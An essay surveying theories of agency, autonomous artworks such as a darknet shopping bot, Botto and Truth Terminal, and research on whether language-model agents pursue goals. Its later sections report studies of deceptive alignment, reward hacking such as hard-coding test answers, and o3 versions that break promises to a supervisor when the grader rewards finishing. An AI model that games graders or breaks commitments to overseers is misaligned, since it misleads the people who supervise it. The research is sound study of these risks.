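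The language-model agent is the only system in the table that could adapt without waiting for a person or a new round of training. If the text it is working from includes the error message, it can try a different command. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of agency on Kenton and colleagues'. Under this definition, a system must choose actions that serve an objective, represent the effects of its actions, and adapt when those effects change. The paper rates a thermostat's adaptation as "none". A language model adapts by using the context of its session, and an advanced robotic gripper adapts by updating its policy. The definition doesn't require a system to choose its own goals, so an agent that does only what its user asks can still qualify.

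They gave language models a low rating for representing consequences, because a model has learned correlations between prompts and responses. That rating seems too low for an agent that runs commands and reads the results, since each result is evidence about what the command does.

Adaptation can also happen at very different speeds. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out that a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur. On this view, Sims's population and the language-model agent both adapt, but only the agent could do so before its user has time to intervene.

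### Agents made of several parts

The row for AARON with Cohen counts a person and a program as one system. Whether to treat two parts as one system is also a question in actor-critic learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. The actor chooses the actions that the critic scores most highly, and the critic is trained to predict the reward accurately. Together they pursue a high reward, though neither aims at it directly.

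Kenton and colleagues warned that someone who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings. They also drew a simpler diagram with a single agent pursuing the reward, which they said was also accurate. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) proved that, in a case with one action, the simpler description makes the same predictions as the detailed one, including when someone changes how the parts work.

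Jørgensen and colleagues needed to exclude empty goals. If every outcome counts as equally good, for example, even a rock meets the goal perfectly. They therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its rule for acting would differ between at least two states of the rest of the system.

They then proved that parts that never adapt can't combine into a non-trivial agent, as long as the simpler description keeps every distinction among the combined system's inputs. A pair of dice and a printed number table are therefore still a device, however long the table is. The theorem doesn't rule out an agent made of AARON and Cohen, because Cohen adapts.

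Combining adaptive parts doesn't always produce one agent either. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their own country would pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. When each country used the median vote, the prediction errors were 88.6% smaller than if they had assumed no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the errors were 9.3% larger than if they had assumed no change. Every citizen still had preferences and responded to the others, but the random choice made the country hard to predict as one agent. The model was deliberately simple, so it illustrates the method rather than how real countries behave.

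Kenton and colleagues' procedure can make the opposite mistake, treating separate agents as one when they want the same thing. In one of their examples, a person and a robot share a goal, and the procedure wrongly assigns all their decisions to one agent. It could make the same mistake with LeWitt and a drafter who wanted exactly the drawing he wanted.

### Which variables to include

Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who helped write *Discovering Agents*, and their colleagues criticized it in a 2024 paper on measuring goal-directedness. They object that someone has to label certain variables as "mechanisms", and that the answer depends on these labels. A mechanism determines how one thing depends on others. The 0.75 chance of moving as chosen is an example.

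In the paper's example, a mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes to it. Whether the procedure finds an agent depends on how the cheese's position is labelled, even though the mouse and the cheese do exactly the same things either way. If the position is labelled as an ordinary fact, the mouse follows one fixed rule, "go to the side with the cheese", and the procedure finds no agent. If the position is labelled as part of the mechanism that determines where each move leads, the mouse changes its policy whenever the cheese moves, and the procedure finds an agent.

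*Discovering Agents* gives a partial answer to this. In repeated trials, a change to a mechanism lasts from one trial to the next, so the mouse can learn about it, while a change to an ordinary fact affects only one trial. This distinction works well for a mouse in a box but is less helpful for a language-model agent, whose weights stay the same throughout a session. If the agent tries a new command after an error, an observer could say either that its policy has changed or that the same policy has received new text.

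Abel and colleagues argue that agency depends on a frame of reference, partly because of this kind of ambiguity. One observer may count any change in a system's output as adaptation, while another may count only a change in the rule that connects inputs to outputs. Even a thermostat adapts by the first standard. A trained language model never adapts by the second, but then someone could also describe a person as a fixed rule for turning a lifetime of experience into behaviour.

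It seems better to ask whether, when actions have different effects, the system changes its behaviour in a way that still tends to bring about the outcome. The thermostat with the cooler fails this test, and so does *Musicolour*, if its goal is to make the musician vary her playing. The language-model agent passes when it finds another way to save the file. These results don't depend on whether the system has changed its rule or followed a more complicated one, but they still depend on which outcome we choose to look at.

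Leaving out a variable can also change which variable counts as the decision. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, and the finished thermometer gives readings that are either correct or not. A researcher who includes all three variables finds that the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If the researcher leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if they leave out the readings, the goal becomes producing a particular kind of thermometer. Kenton and colleagues consider all three descriptions reasonable.

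Something similar could happen with AARON. Suppose a researcher recorded only its drawings and Cohen's opinions of them over several decades. The drawings would change when his opinions did, because he kept revising the program. Without knowing this, the researcher might conclude that AARON was trying to please Cohen.

Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues' results as evidence that whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on an "arbitrary" choice of variables. That word seems too strong, because Kenton and colleagues recommend variables that matter to the question, that someone can measure and change, and that don't overlap in meaning. These rules allow several choices but exclude many bad ones. *Agency from a causal perspective* also says that the answer depends on the variables. In its example, Mr Jones waters his grass with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks,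 he has no agency in a model that covers only the sprinkler and the grass, although he can still walk around his garden.

A more recent criticism is that methods like Kenton and colleagues' describe agents only from outside. According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), the results of such methods may depend on the level of agency the observer assumes. Discussions of morality and free will usually require a higher level of agency than most methods based on the intentional stance initially assume. This is a good reason not to treat passing the adaptation test as proof of moral responsibility. It is a weaker objection to using the test to predict a system's behavior, because an observer's assumptions don't determine whether the system finds a way around an obstacle.

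MacDermott and colleagues also object that the test gives only a yes or a no, while goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that the test is hard to run on a real system. But they concede that their own score may not hold up in new conditions, where Kenton and colleagues' approach is strong. They suggest recalculating the score after changing the conditions, which could show how much of the apparent goal remains.

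Whether to include the process that created a system can depend on the purpose of the test. A company that wants to know whether its current model will work around a new restriction tonight should leave out the training process, because nobody will retrain the model before then. If the company wants to know how the restriction will affect the next model, it should include training, which may reward getting around the restriction.

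## Artworks given money and standing orders, 2014 to 2026

When a system breaks the law or costs people money, somebody may have to answer for it, which is another reason it matters whether we count its makers as part of it. Three artworks have raised this problem outside the gallery by buying things, selling things or moving a market. For each, we can ask who set the goal, what the program could change, who could stop it and who answered for the outcome.

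### A laptop that bought ecstasy

Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo work together as !Mediengruppe Bitnik. In 2014 they curated an exhibition at Kunst Halle St. Gallen in Switzerland about the darknet, the part of the internet where software hides users' identities, and wrote a program for it called *Random Darknet Shopper*. In Right Click Save's *The Art of Hacking Surveillance Systems* (2026), they explain that they gave the program $100 a week from the exhibition budget for twelve weeks. It ran on a laptop on the gallery wall. Once a week it picked an item at random from Agora, a darknet market, paid in bitcoin and had the seller post the item to the gallery for display.

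The first purchase was a set of master keys that supposedly opened emergency-access gates in Britain. Others included a pair of trainers, a baseball cap with a hidden camera and a scan of a Hungarian passport. The sixth was a pack of ten ecstasy pills from Germany, according to Kunsthaus Zurich's *Refuse to be Human* (2021). Vice reported that the pills cost $48.

The program bought one item a week from Agora's sellers, and nothing in the parcels affected the next order. It had no goal, and Weisskopf didn't claim that it had one. In Exposing the Invisible's *Anonymity*, she described the systems that interested the duo as "Not intelligent, but autonomous", which is close to Galanter's functional autonomy. But she told Eveleth (2015), in *My robot bought illegal drugs*, that visitors looked at the twelve items and tried to imagine the shopper's personality.

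The program still paid a drug dealer and brought ten doses of a dangerous drug into a public building. The pills hurt nobody, but only because of how people handled them afterwards. If the artists had given the program the address of a house with small children, the same random purchase could have killed someone.

On 12 January 2015, the morning after the exhibition closed, the St. Gallen public prosecutor's office seized the computer and the purchases. Three months later it returned everything except the ecstasy pills, which it had destroyed, and dropped the case. In its order, the office wrote that possessing the ecstasy had been a reasonable means of starting a public debate, and that the interest in the questions raised by the work justified a small risk to other people. Thomas Hansjakob, speaking for the St. Gallen authorities, gave the further reason that the artists had never intended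 to sell or take the pills (quoted in The Washington Times, 2015).

Neither reason depends on the random choice, since an artist who had picked the same pills herself for a display case could have given both. The prosecutor seems to have treated possession as the artists' act and excused it, rather than blaming the bot or finding that nobody was responsible. Kunsthaus Zurich says the decision also cleared the bot of all charges, but according to Vice the authorities had never charged even the artists.

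Smoljo accepted responsibility from the start. Splinter's *Robots are starting to break the law* quotes him as saying "we are responsible for everything the bot does, as we executed the code". Weisskopf was less willing to concede that they had committed an offence, and told Vice that they had never possessed the drugs in the usual sense of having them in a pocket.

The law professor Ryan Calo had discussed almost this case before it happened. In *A Robot Really Committed A Crime*, he points out that criminal law commonly requires an intending mind. Someone who programs a random shopper intends to surprise herself, not to buy contraband, so there might be "crimes without perpetrators". But he told Splinter that the artists' liability depends on the wording of the law. A ban on *knowingly* buying drugs might not cover them, while a ban on doing so *recklessly* might, because they could be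 nearly certain that something illegal would turn up. He also thought that leaving the bot on the darknet until it found contraband would be hard to distinguish from intending it to.

The bot's record suggests that it was more likely than not to break the law, though Vice thought it possible, "maybe even likely", that it would have obeyed it. If each purchase had a one-in-twelve chance of being illegal, the chance of twelve legal purchases in a row would be (11/12)¹², or 35%. If the passport scan also counts as illegal, the chance falls to (10/12)¹², or 11%. Twelve purchases are a small sample, but the artists thought the risk serious enough to consult a lawyer before they started.

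Burkhard Schafer, a professor of computational legal theory at the University of Edinburgh, told Eveleth that the law has ways of dealing with such cases. If an electric drill injures someone, the question is whether the owner or the manufacturer was at fault. Unlike a drill, a dog has goals, and its owner can't control everything it does, but the owner is still responsible for harm he could have foreseen.

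### What Botto is trained to get

Botto, which the artist Mario Klingemann launched in 2021, also runs week after week, but the results affect what it does next. Botto's documentation describes it as "a fully autonomous artist". In a typical week:

1. A program combines random words and phrases into prompts.
2. Several image generators, such as Stable Diffusion, turn the prompts into as many as 70,000 pictures.
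3. A "taste model", which predicts how people will vote, selects 350 pictures and adds them to a pool of about 1,050.
4. Holders of the project's cryptocurrency, BOTTO, compare pictures two at a time and vote.
5. The winner goes to auction as an NFT, a record of ownership on a blockchain, and the 349 least popular pictures leave the pool.

The votes work as a fitness function. The program reuses features of prompts that produced popular pictures, and developers train the taste model to imitate the voters. People with more BOTTO have more say in which picture wins, but the training limits their influence. For example, 500 votes from 500 people count for more than 2,000 from one person. The system also selects some pictures unlike the earlier ones to keep Botto from settling into a niche too quickly.

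Voters judge a shrinking share of Botto's pictures. Fortune (2023) reported that Botto made 4,000 to 8,000 a week, so the 350 that voters saw were at least one in 23. At 70,000 a week, voters see one in 200, and Botto discards the rest based on a prediction of their taste.

If the voters came to prefer ugly pictures, Botto's later prompts and selections would change without anybody rewriting the code. Botto therefore pursues votes in much the same sense that Sims's evolution loop pursued speed. Sale prices, by contrast, are not currently used in the training, according to the documentation. Klingemann told Fortune (2025) that Botto tries to sell its images, and that selling them "makes money that keeps it alive". This sounds like the stricter standard that Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton proposed, on which a system has a purpose of its own only if something is at stake for it. But if collectors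 stopped buying, the program would go on making pictures for the same voters until somebody stopped paying for the computers.

Money affects the pictures through the voters, who receive a share of it. Klingemann admitted to Fortune that voters may be torn between choosing what they like and choosing what they think will sell.

### Who decides for Botto

*Botto* (Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein, 2022) reports 42 sales for more than 770 units of the cryptocurrency ether, worth about $2.47 million at the time. At first the project spent the proceeds on buying and destroying BOTTO tokens, which was meant to make the remaining tokens more valuable. Later it paid 40% to active voters, put 40% into a shared treasury and used 20% to make BOTTO easier to trade. In October 2025 token holders voted 99.6% in favour of *BIP-83 (C): Liquidity Management Restructure*, a proposal by hudsonsims.eth that ended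 the 20% contribution. A companion proposal would give 50% of revenue to the treasury, 40% to voters and 10% to people who had earned reputation points.

Botto nearly got some money of its own. In 2025 the holders approved MannyBotto's *BIP-78*, a plan to put 5% of revenue into a "Botto Autonomy Wallet". Several people would control the wallet jointly at first, and an AI agent would eventually take over. A later vote on MannyBotto's *BIP-78 v2* kept the 40/40/20 split and left nothing for the wallet.

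Rule changes go through a forum discussion and then a 72-hour vote, which the project's team launches. Only Klingemann works on the AI part of the code. He adjusts how votes affect the training and adds abilities that the holders have approved. Since July 2024, he has also been able to add new image generators himself within agreed limits. He enforces a rule that nobody may touch up a picture or write a prompt for Botto. Even so, the holders choose each period's theme from ten that a language model suggests and pick the description of each finished work from five to ten drafts.

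The rule against interference excludes only one kind of human control. Klingemann and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that presenting a machine as an agent "can obscure the large human role in the system". They cite the experiment by Epstein and others in which such descriptions changed how people assigned credit. The rule may also create a financial problem for the project. Botto's guidelines favour image generators whose terms let the organisation hold full copyright in the pictures, but in the United States, the less people contribute to a picture, the weaker the claim to copyright in it.

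In June 2025 the holders gave Botto two research agents and a database of its own history with more than 100,000 entries. One agent writes reports on possible themes, and the other follows about 45 art websites and 75 newsletters. Botto's proposal also describes a future "meta agent" that could suggest projects, request new tools and perhaps carry out its own plans. The people running Botto would build a prototype and then decide how much autonomy to give it. According to Botto's *Agents*, people set up the agents for now, but Botto may do so itself "when it matures enough".

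### What Truth Terminal wrote and what people did

Andy Ayrey had a language model write the posts for Truth Terminal, an account on the social network X. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* corrects the popular version of the story, in which the model got money from an investor and created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, whose value passed $225 million within days. Squiffs, in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, described the account as "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence".

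The model contributed text. It wrote about plans to launch a token, discussed terms with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and repeatedly mentioned a crude internet joke that it called Goatseus Maximus.

Ayrey decided which of this text the public would read. He said the posts were the model's own, but International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that he filtered its responses first, "to check for isms and infohazards". Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* also says that he approved the posts. Protos adds that he admitted the system was only semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion. How much he shaped the account depends on how selective he was. If he blocked only an occasional draft, the account was mostly the model's work, but if he published only the best one in a hundred, he was its editor.

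Other people supplied the money. Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin in July 2024. For months, hundreds of people promoted their own tokens to the account. That October somebody else turned the joke into a token called GOAT, and its buyers coaxed the model into discussing it so that more people would buy. The model's endorsement is therefore poor evidence that it wanted the price to rise, because a model that merely continued the conversations people started could have endorsed GOAT too.

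On 21 October, Ayrey disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT. According to IQ.wiki's *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT)*, he hoped to benefit from the token but said that trading on his inside knowledge would go against his integrity. He wanted to protect people who had followed the hype without understanding how the parts of the system affected one another. The disclosure was useful to them because it showed that the person approving the posts had a financial interest in their content.

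### Freedom to act and talk of wanting

| | *Random Darknet Shopper* | Botto | Truth Terminal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who set the goal? | The artists, who wanted a sample of darknet goods; the program had no goal | Klingemann chose votes as the target, and voters supply the taste | Ayrey set up the account, and traders pursued profits through it |
| What could the program change? | Which item it bought | Prompts, pictures and which ones reached the voters | The wording of draft posts |
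| Who could stop it? | The artists or the gallery, by switching off the laptop | Klingemann through the code, or token holders by vote | Ayrey, before each post |
| Who answered for the outcome? | The artists, until the prosecutor dropped the case | Nobody in particular; token holders share the decisions and the money | Ayrey answered questions about his role, while buyers risked their own money |

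The simplest program, *Random Darknet Shopper*, had the most freedom to act. It finished each purchase before anyone had seen what it was buying. The model that wrote about its plans and asked for money could not publish a sentence without Ayrey, so the way the two works sounded was a poor guide to which one needed supervision.

The program had no goal to correct, but the artists could still have prevented the drug purchase by approving each order or excluding Agora's drug listings. Approval gave less protection in Truth Terminal's case, because Ayrey could hold back a post but could not control the traders who acted on it after he published it.

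## Whether language-model agents pursue goals, 2019 to 2026

Ayrey had to post the text that Truth Terminal's model wrote, but developers have connected many other language models to programs that act directly on their output. These agents often behave as someone pursuing a goal would, and researchers have begun to test what causes this behaviour.

### From text predictor to agent

A language model takes a text and estimates how likely each possible token is to come next. A program uses these estimates to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A model trained only to predict the next token might continue a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers therefore train it further on requests and good responses, until the most likely continuation of a request is an attempt to fulfil it.

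Turning such a model into an agent usually involves giving it tools and memory. A tool is another program, such as a web search, that the model can run by writing a command in an agreed format. Memory can be as simple as a record of the session that the surrounding program feeds back to the model.

The experiments in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a very simple version of the loop that Tallinn had described in 2011. In one run, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build the tallest possible tower from two of four simulated blocks, which it could measure only inexactly:

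1. The program told the model that it was "an agent inhabiting an interactive environment", described the task and listed the commands.
2. The model wrote that it should measure all the blocks, followed by a command to measure block a.
3. The program carried out the command and added the reading, 9.68 cm, to the text.
4. The model received the whole text so far and wrote its next command. It measured every block once, then went back to a and d because they seemed tallest. One new reading for a was only 7.08 cm, so it kept measuring.
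5. After ten measurements it had the program stack d on a, which was the right answer.

The system got feedback only from the growing text. Everitt and colleagues also tried models trained to reason at length, but these often broke the loop by generating the program's replies themselves instead of stopping for the real ones. They could do this because a text predictor can continue either side of an exchange.

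People disagree about which of these systems to call agents. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, quotes Anthropic's 2024 definition of agents as systems where language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Bent proposes stricter requirements, under which an agent must have a measurable effect on its environment, pursue objectives over several steps and keep track of state between interactions. A chatbot that answers each message separately does not meet these requirements. The block-stacking system seems to meet them, even though the researchers chose its objective, because Bent allows objectives to come from outside the system.

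### Training for one objective and getting another

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four colleagues described how training might also give a system an objective that nobody chose. Their paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possibilities, such as plans, for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser because it searches for network weights that do well on the training score. The network it finds may simply react to its inputs, but on some tasks the best network available may be one that does its own searching, which they called learned optimisation.

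A network's objective can differ from the training score because training selects for behaviour, and many objectives lead to the same behaviour in familiar conditions. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose objective is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to get dust is to clean the floor, so the robot scores well. In a house with potted plants, it might start vacuuming up the soil.

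They also described a more worrying case, which they called deceptive alignment. Suppose a system has an objective that extends beyond the current round of training, understands that training will change it if it scores badly, and expects training to end. It then has a reason to behave well until training is over, whatever its objective.

A system can also learn the wrong thing without searching. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing program that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin it was rewarded for. During training, the coin had always been at the right-hand end. The program may have had the goal of reaching that end, or only a habit of running right.

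An agent's apparent goal can therefore have at least three sources:

| Source | Example | What should change the behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt | "Build the tallest tower" | A different instruction |
| A goal instilled by training | Getting dust into the vacuum cleaner | An easier way to get dust, which should make the robot change its methods |
| A habit that resembles a goal | Running right | Removing whatever triggers the habit; making it useless should have no effect |

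Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models by computations that particular contexts switch on. He quotes an example of an AI that grabs any rubbish that appears near the centre of its view. This AI would clean a room much like one that wanted the room clean, but it presumably wouldn't look for rubbish under the sofa.

Language models complicate the 2019 account because they can search in writing. In another block task, Gemini 2.0 Flash had to divide three blocks into two towers of similar height. It wrote out every possible division (each one twice), compared the heights and chose the best. This was a search for the highest-scoring option, but the prompt supplied the objective, so the search gives no evidence that training had instilled one.

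### How much effort goes into the prompt's goal

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. Earlier measures, such as maximum entropy goal-directedness, do not separate the two. Everitt and colleagues tried to do so by comparing a model's results with what its own skills should allow:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result)

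For example, if four blocks have random heights between 5 and 10 cm, a tower of two blocks picked at random averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17 cm. Suppose a model measures single blocks well enough that it should reach 16.8 cm, but it averages only 16.2 cm. It beats random picking by 1.2 cm instead of 1.8 cm, so its score is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. A model that measured badly could still score 1 by doing as well as its poor measurements allowed.

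Everitt and colleagues tested each of a model's skills separately to estimate how well it would do if it used them fully. In one task, the model only had to find the height of a single block, and they recorded its errors. Then they ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of that size to the true heights and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the model had to plan two equal towers, build them, or do both without knowing the heights in advance. In the building tasks, the program replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

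They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

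This matters because the readings were imprecise. A typical error was 10% of a block's height, or 0.5 to 1 cm, while the average gap between one block and the next tallest in a set of four is 1 cm. Averaging four readings halves the error. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got 11.32 cm for one of them, although no block was taller than 10 cm. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but continued, "However, for now, I'll proceed".

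The length of the text a model has to handle doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single long session, and the models mostly did better than when they had to manage the whole task. Instructions to "really go for it" improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's towers a little, but the towers were still well short of what its skills allowed.

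The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about each model. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and these models are now old. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly. The score therefore can't distinguish whether a model that stops measuring early is weakly directed at building the tower or strongly directed at finishing.

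### A key that opened nothing

Persistence can also mislead. In the block experiments, some weaker models got stuck repeating the same measuring command. Someone who only counted measurements would have mistaken this for unusual dedication.

Arghal and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, on mazes drawn in text. The model moved one square at a time towards a goal and could see the whole maze, so it didn't need to explore. In open grids, all its moves were on a shortest path, but in the densest mazes only 67% were. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the route rather than defaulting to a particular direction.

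In some mazes, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key. It succeeded in all 100 runs, treating the key as a means to the goal in the prompt.

Then Arghal and colleagues removed the door. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. About 97% of all moves were optimal, so only around one move in fifty was a mistake towards the key, and some of those would have happened by chance.

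A further test offered two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in matching mazes without a key. Arghal and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the key, but with about 100 runs of each kind, a four-point gap could easily be chance.

They suggest that the pull comes from associations the model learned in training, such as linking keys with progress in games. That would make it a habit, which fits the numbers better than a goal of collecting keys. A model with that goal should have picked up the key far more often than 17% of the time, since nothing prevented it. The prompt may also have contributed by explaining what keys and doors were. A person who had just read those instructions might pick up the key in case it was useful.

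To find out what information the model was using, Arghal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly. They were poor at identifying walls, but on average they placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

These reconstructed maps help explain some of the mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map the probe had recovered, so the model may have been heading for the goal using an imprecise map. With only four possible moves, though, some wrong moves would match such a map by chance.

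The internal activity also changed as the model reasoned. A probe could predict the model's next move 41.5% of the time before it wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The accuracy of the recovered maps fell from 75% to 60% over the same span. The model seems to have something like a short plan, but the signal is weak beyond a few moves. The best probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing.

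A probe can recover information that the model never uses. Changing the activity in a single layer did not change the model's moves, and Arghal and colleagues had to alter every layer at once to have an effect. Their probes therefore show that information about the goal is present, but not which part of it guides the model's moves.

### Siding with the grader

The most direct evidence for a goal instilled by training comes from Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI. They studied reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. If the grader rewards what users want, a model that seeks reward will behave identically to one that aims to serve users, so the experimenters had to create situations in which the two aims conflicted.

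They did this by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones. They trained another copy on documents that said the opposite. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared their quotation marks:

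gap = ln(odds of double marks if the grader prefers them) − ln(odds of double marks if users prefer them)

A positive gap means the model's choices follow the grader's preference. A fixed habit does not easily explain such a gap, because a model that always used double marks would have a gap of zero.

The documents must give the grader and users conflicting tastes, because in early trials that described only one party's taste, models assumed that others shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leaders, learned that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leaders must want it too. Højmark and colleagues also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because models often recognised this as a test. One model chose the users' style because it reasoned that graders would reward it for doing so.

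They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run, before any safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, together covering three features of coding style and every pairing of grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and European law. Averaged over 14 kinds of task, the later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three. The gaps among the other three changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents about authority.

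In another experiment, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using that tool. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Change in the odds |
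| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 times |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 times |

The late version broke promises at close to the 87% rate before the experimenters introduced the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do this. It stopped because it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' test with the mouse and the cheese, except that here the experimenters changed only the model's beliefs.

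The result comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the rise was small or uncertain on two of the four main kinds of task. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tasks it suggested that a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this more to that model's training than to the method. Their definition covers models that seek the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to their weights. Only the second kind would be close to Hubinger's deceptive case.

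In December 2026 the blogger vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the finding on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This may mean that Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues, who had needed many attempts to get their own documents right, had warned that a negative result on a new model could also come from documents that did not work well on it.

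Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* takes a middle position on current models in general. They routinely do things nobody intended in order to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program. The essay describes this behaviour as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like a motivation.

### Why such a trait might spread

Reinforcement learning makes a trait more common if attempts that show it tend to score higher. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. They hope that finding the pressure behind an unwanted trait will let developers remove the cause instead of treating the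 symptoms.

An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to examine when training should favour reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

A made-up example shows why this could happen. Suppose a trick that works on only one kind of task appears once in 10 attempts at that task, while reasoning about the grader appears once in 1,000 attempts but helps on every task. If there is only one kind of task, the trick will probably appear after about 10 attempts, and training will reinforce it. If there are 1,000 equally common kinds, a particular trick will take about 10,000 attempts to appear, while reasoning about the grader will still take only about 1,000.

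In this example, the two appear equally quickly when there are 100 kinds of task. If reasoning about the grader were ten times rarer, that would take 1,000 kinds. The toy model in *Physics of RL* also has a boundary of this general form, roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

Neither approach requires the trait to be a goal. Selection can spread a habit just as well, as it spread falling among Sims's tower-shaped creatures. Both approaches can help explain why later versions of o3 sided more with the grader, but they don't show what happens inside the model when it does so.

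### Interpretations without goals

Everitt and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that language models "aren't best understood as agents at all". They cite a 2025 article in Science by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, who compare large models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others have learned. On this view, the model's attraction to a useless key reflects how people write about games and is not evidence about the model's goals.

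That may well explain the key, but it explains the promise-breaking less well. Højmark and colleagues held the task constant and varied only what the documents said about the grader, so pointing to what people have written in general doesn't predict which copy would break its promise. It also doesn't explain why the difference grew during reinforcement learning. And people get many of their own goals from their culture, so a pattern that came from human writing could still work as a goal.

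Rajcic and Søgaard would ask which goal the late version of o3 had. They extend their doubts about the mouse and the cheese to a language model that might be trying to block administrators' access to its weights. In the o3 experiment, the model could have been pursuing the grader's approval, a high score or a completed task, and the documents in the promise experiment did little to distinguish these goals. A further experiment could distinguish some of them, for instance by convincing one copy of the model that the grader's scores no longer affected its training.

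Another interpretation is that the model plays a character who has goals. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued for this in 2023, using the game of twenty questions. A chatbot may say it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If the player regenerates the final answer several times from the same point in the game, the chatbot may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies. An agent's goal could be unsettled in the same way, with the text so far fitting several characters who want different things.

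This reading fits the models that invented the program's replies, since they were writing every part in the scene. It also implies that repeated runs of the same task should sometimes produce different characters. In the promise experiment, the late version that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise in 87% of about 300 runs, so if it was playing a character, it was nearly always the same one.
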